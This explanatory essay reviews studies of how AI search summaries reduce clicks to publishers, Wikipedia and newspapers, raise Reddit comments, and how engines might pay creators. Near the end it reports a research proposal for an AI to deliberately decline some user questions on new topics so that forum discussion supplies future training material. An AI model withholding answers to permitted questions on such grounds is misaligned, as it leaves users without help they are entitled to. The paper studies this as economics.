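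Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. People installed a Chrome extension that either left Google alone or hid its AI Overviews, so the two groups should have asked similar questions on average. In the April version of the paper, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, the figure Xu and colleagues quote. According to PPC Land, the June revision covers 1,065 desktop users and gives 39.8%. Searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%, and people were no happier with their searches. The experimental drop in clicks is somewhat smaller than the observational one, as expected if the kind of question explains part of the observational drop.

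Clicks on advertisements did not change, so Google did not share the publishers' loss, at least at first. The registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, was to follow people for two weeks, which is long enough to measure clicks but too short for publishers to respond.

### Why the Wikipedia figure fell from 15% to 5%

The current version of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by about 5%. The widely quoted figure of a 15% loss in traffic comes from the paper's February 2026 version.

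Both versions compare English articles with the same articles in other languages, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. The February version uses all daily page views of 52,262 English articles and compares them with those of the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions. The current version counts only visits directly from search engines, and compares about half a million English articles with their German and French versions over 13 months. After the introduction, English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and by 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

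The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison language. Against Japanese, over a shorter period, the current version of the paper gives a fall of 16.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has such a different audience. They also found that the result holds if the languages drifted apart for unrelated reasons after the launch, as long as that drift was no more than 40% of the largest such drift before the launch for German, and 35% for French. The evidence for a loss is therefore reasonable, but the 5% estimate is not precise.

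A 5% loss is compatible with a 40% fall in clicks because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and many searches produce no AI Overview. Suppose, using invented shares, that half of English Wikipedia's search visits came from Americans and that an overview appeared for a quarter of their searches. A 40% loss on those searches would reduce total search visits by 0.5 × 0.25 × 40% = 5%.

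### More comments on Reddit

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found an effect in the other direction. They compared Reddit's general communities, which AI Overviews can cite, with its adult communities, which Google lists in its ordinary results but keeps out of AI Overviews. They followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and treated August 15, 2024, when Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the effect.

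The average general community went from 105.36 comments a day to 114.54, while the average adult community went from 32.27 to 28.83. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(114.54 − 105.36) − (28.83 − 32.27) = 12.6 comments a day,

or 12.0% of the earlier level in general communities. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the growth came mostly from new participants.

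More than a quarter of this effect comes from the decline in adult communities, which may have had other causes. The general communities had also begun to gain on the adult ones before August. Zhang and colleagues read this as an early effect of the American launch in May, but it could be part of a separate trend. They have no data on visits, so they infer from the comments that Google sent people to Reddit.

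They suggest that an AI summary can supply a fact but can't replace a discussion. The summary satisfies someone who wants to know the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still follow the link. Consistent with this, the gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities that a language model classified as experience-based as in those it classified as fact-based.

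Most of that advantage vanished after August 2025, when Google launched AI Mode worldwide. AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. The study's estimates imply that the gain in daily comments fell from 17.2 to 4.6 in experience-based communities and from 7.7 to 4.8 in fact-based ones. Experience-based communities therefore no longer gained more comments than fact-based ones.

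The timing supports this explanation, since the effect was steady from April to July 2025 and then dropped. But AI Mode seems too small to have caused the whole drop, since Similarweb put it at only 6.8% of searches more than a year later. Either people who might have joined a Reddit discussion were unusually quick to adopt AI Mode, or something else changed in the same months.

### Fewer visits and less publishing

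A site can lose visitors and keep publishing, at least for a while. The Reddit study found no clear effect on the number of new posts or the number of people writing them, though there may have been a small one. Visiting and publishing are also hard to separate on Reddit, because visitors write comments that an engine might cite, such as one about ten years in the same office chair.

The strongest sign that people are contributing less online comes from research on chatbots, not AI search. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Earlier studies suggest that a larger audience encourages people to write and maintain Wikipedia articles, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure whether editors did less after the site lost search traffic.

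The newspapers that Zhao and Berman studied did not shift away from journalism. Editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of their job advertisements, and the growth in new web addresses on their sites was mostly in images. But the study covers only the period before AI Overviews, so it provides little evidence of how newspapers coped with the larger losses that may have followed.

Xu and colleagues cite reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Journalists tend to report extreme cases like these. In a survey of premium publishers, the median fall in Google referrals was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. There is good evidence that AI answers take visits from many sites, but the evidence that they have reduced the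 supply of honest pages is still mostly single cases and findings about chatbots.

### What happened when newspapers blocked AI crawlers

Publishers can turn away AI crawlers using robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated visitors should not visit. About 75% of the 30 newspaper sites in Zhao and Berman's main sample used it to turn away an OpenAI crawler at some point after mid-2023.

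The newspapers blocked AI crawlers at different times, so Zhao and Berman could compare those that had just done so with those that had not yet done so or never did. Within six weeks, total visits to the blocking sites had fallen by about 7% relative to the others. Some of the lost visits could have been from crawlers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the browsing records of a panel of American households. The estimated fall was 6%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 14% to a rise of 2%. With another statistical method, the estimated fall was only 2%.

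The negative effect was clearest for the largest publishers and did not appear among the smallest. In the main sample, it was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

Such a quick loss is also hard to explain. Few readers came from AI links before May 2024, so Zhao and Berman suggest that AI systems mentioned blocked newspapers less often and that people then thought of visiting them less. Six weeks seems a short time for that, especially since blocking does not remove what a model has already learned. I would be cautious about the 7%, but there is no sign that blocking protected the newspapers' traffic.

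Han, Zheng and Rui (2025) found in *Should News Organizations Share Data with Generative AI?* that news organizations that cooperated with AI companies had a net gain in visits. The researchers attribute the gain to direct links and greater brand awareness. Organizations that sign such agreements may be the ones that expected to gain, but the result is consistent with the blocking study.

### Opt-outs in the UK and the EU

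Google has promised publishers new controls over AI features in search. Mrinalini Loew, who manages Google's relations with the wider search ecosystem, said Google will test them in the UK before offering them worldwide, according to Stronach's article *Study* on the trade site MediaCat UK. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the Movement for an Open Web, called the rules only a first step. He objected that they give publishers no way to earn money from AI use, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce them against Google.

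Xu and colleagues note that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission have begun looking at AI Overviews. In June 2025, a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for AI providers to pay publishers whose copyrighted content their models use, but it created no legal duty to do so.

An opt-out also gives a single publisher little bargaining power. If an independent chair reviewer withdraws, the engine can answer from another reviewer's page, or from ErgoChair's. The answer may get worse without bringing the reviewer any more visits. Opt-outs can also make manipulation easier when the publishers that need readers leave and the promoters stay.

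### Paying for effort

In the model by Wu and colleagues, where pages rank by effort, an engine can pay publishers as well as cite them. Readers look at the page in place j with probability pⱼ and then click with a probability equal to its publisher's effort x, so the publisher's payoff is

x × pⱼ − the cost of effort x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two chair reviewers compete for first place in the results. Everybody looks at the first result, and 60% look at the second. Each reviewer earns their effort, x, times the share of people who look, minus a cost of x². The second-placed reviewer does best with an effort of 0.3, which earns 0.09, while the leader can settle at 0.5 and earn 0.25. But the second reviewer can take first place with an effort of 0.51. The two keep outdoing each other until effort reaches 0.9, where first place also earns only 0.09. One then drops back to 0.3,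 the other drops to 0.5, and the cycle repeats.

The game has no pure equilibrium. Wu and colleagues prove that when publishers have equal costs, the game has exactly one mixed equilibrium, in which each publisher chooses its effort at random from the same distribution. In this example, effort ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and averages 0.65.

Researchers gave 50 people 24 search tasks on an imitation search engine to see how AI Overviews change what readers look at. Without an overview, readers looked at an estimated average of 4.66 of the ten pages. This fell to 3.10 with an overview that had no citations, then rose to 3.82 with one that had four. Everyone saw the three designs in that order, so tiredness may explain part of the fall, but it cannot explain the rise.

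If the two reviewers each lost a third of their readers' attention, their average effort would also fall by a third, to 0.44. If the engine then paid whichever page ranked first 0.2 per unit of effort, average effort would rise to 0.55. Also paying the second page at the same rate would cost about three-quarters more but raise average effort only to 0.57, because paying for second place weakens the incentive to rank first. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that when publishers have equal costs, under fairly broad conditions, the best scheme pays the same rate at every rank except the last, which gets nothing.

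Without well-chosen citations and payments to publishers, AI Overviews reduced the engine's long-run profit in every simulated case, because publishers made less effort and users got worse pages. With them, profit was higher than before AI Overviews in most cases. The gains were largest where good pages are expensive to make and each satisfied user is worth a lot to the engine. For cheap lifestyle content, payment added little to profit.

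### Paying for participation

Wu and colleagues assume that the engine can use every page. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, let each creator decide both how good its content is and whether to share it with a platform's AI. The better the shared content, the better the AI and the more attention it takes from the creators. The platform gives creators a fraction ρ of its income from the AI, and divides this money in proportion to the quality each has shared. A creator earns

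income from its own readers + its part of the AI payments − the cost of its content.

For content of a given quality, the decision to share follows a simple rule. A creator shares if

ρ > own quality / (quality of all human content + quality of an AI built from the others' content).

A creator with a large share of the good content demands a higher payment because withholding it would noticeably weaken the AI. A small creator has less to gain from withholding its content because the AI would lose little.

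Suppose four equally good creators divide one unit of income, and the AI turns each unit of shared quality into half a unit of its own. If nobody shares, each creator earns 0.25. A platform that offers 26% of its AI income can persuade one of them to share, because sharing becomes profitable above 25%. This improves the AI and lowers the threshold for the others to about 22%, so they share too. Each now earns 0.188, less than when nobody shared, but a creator that withdrew alone would earn only 0.182. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma.

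With more creators, each one matters less, and the payment needed to get them all to share can become very small. *Strategic Content Creation* (Ben-Porat, 2025) puts this payment at 1–50% of the AI's income in standard settings. But a payment that keeps creators sharing may be far too low to keep them producing good work. The next table applies the model's formulas to a large market of equally skilled creators, with an AI strong enough to take two-thirds of the attention. The traffic and cost values come from the paper's simulations.

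| Share of AI income paid out | Total quality of human content (no AI = 100) | Income the platform keeps (almost no payment = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 21 | 100 |
| 30% | 41 | 120 |
| 60% | 64 | 98 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

The platform does best when it pays creators 30%, because better human content attracts more visitors. Creators then produce twice as much quality as they would for a very small payment, but less than half as much as they would without the AI. The best percentage for the platform rises as the AI gets stronger. With a weak AI, it is close to the lowest payment that persuades all creators to share their content.

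The model probably exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that only human content attracts people to the platform. It also assumes that creators gain nothing from an AI citation, so in the model they all refuse to share without payment. The newspaper studies suggest that some publishers gain visits by taking part, so real engines may be able to pay them less. In *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025) add that an AI company may also buy content from outside experts, which presumably weakens a publisher's position further.

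*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier model without the sharing decision. The model has a single equilibrium under mild assumptions, and creators can reach it by trial and error. As the table shows, though, a market can settle with much less good content than it had before.

Ben-Porat's talk also covers a way to sustain human content without paying for it. An AI could decline to answer some questions about new topics, so that people discuss them on forums and create the material it needs later. In some versions of the model behind this idea, an AI that always answers gives users only about half the possible long-run benefit. Declining may be hard for an engine whose competitors won't hold back answers, since users can take their questions to them.

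### What a payment should measure

Both payment schemes assume that the platform can see how good each creator's work is. A real engine would have to pay for something it can count, such as visits or citations, and publishers would then try to increase the count. Yesilyurt's site of 50,000 invented statistics cost about $30 to write and received more than 10,000 visits from ChatGPT. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns roughly $9–$31 in advertising per thousand page views. At those rates, 10,000 visits would have earned $90–$310 from advertising, and a payment for each visit or citation would have added to that.

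Paying publishers by a measure such as citations or clicks is safe only if faking the measure costs more than the payment it brings. Paying by citations is therefore unsafe wherever generative engine optimization (GEO) is cheap. Clicks are no better, because software can produce them and a false headline can attract real ones. A fixed fee for each approved publisher removes the reward for inflating a count, but it also removes the reward for doing more work, such as testing another chair for a review.

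Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest paying each source its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to an answer over every order in which the engine could add the sources. Suppose an answer is worth $1 if it contains a chair's true weight limit, and two independent reviewers have each measured it. Each gets 50 cents. If one republishes the same page under another name, the three pages get 33 cents each, and that reviewer collects 67 cents. The engine could instead pay each source only for the value the answer would lose without it. Copies would then earn nothing, but neither would the two honest measurements, because either one is enough for the answer. To reward independent confirmation, an engine has to use something like Shapley values and also work out which pages have the same owner.

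Payments from readers are harder to fake. If an engine divided money according to subscription income, a publisher that bought its own $10 subscriptions would lose money unless each one brought in more than $10 from the engine. Dividing money this way would favour well-known newspapers over free sites and new ones. An engine could also discourage cheating by holding back a publisher's money for a year and cancelling it if the publisher's claims turned out to be false. The delay would matter most to short-lived promotional accounts, but it would also be hard on small reviewers who have to buy the chairs they review before they are paid.
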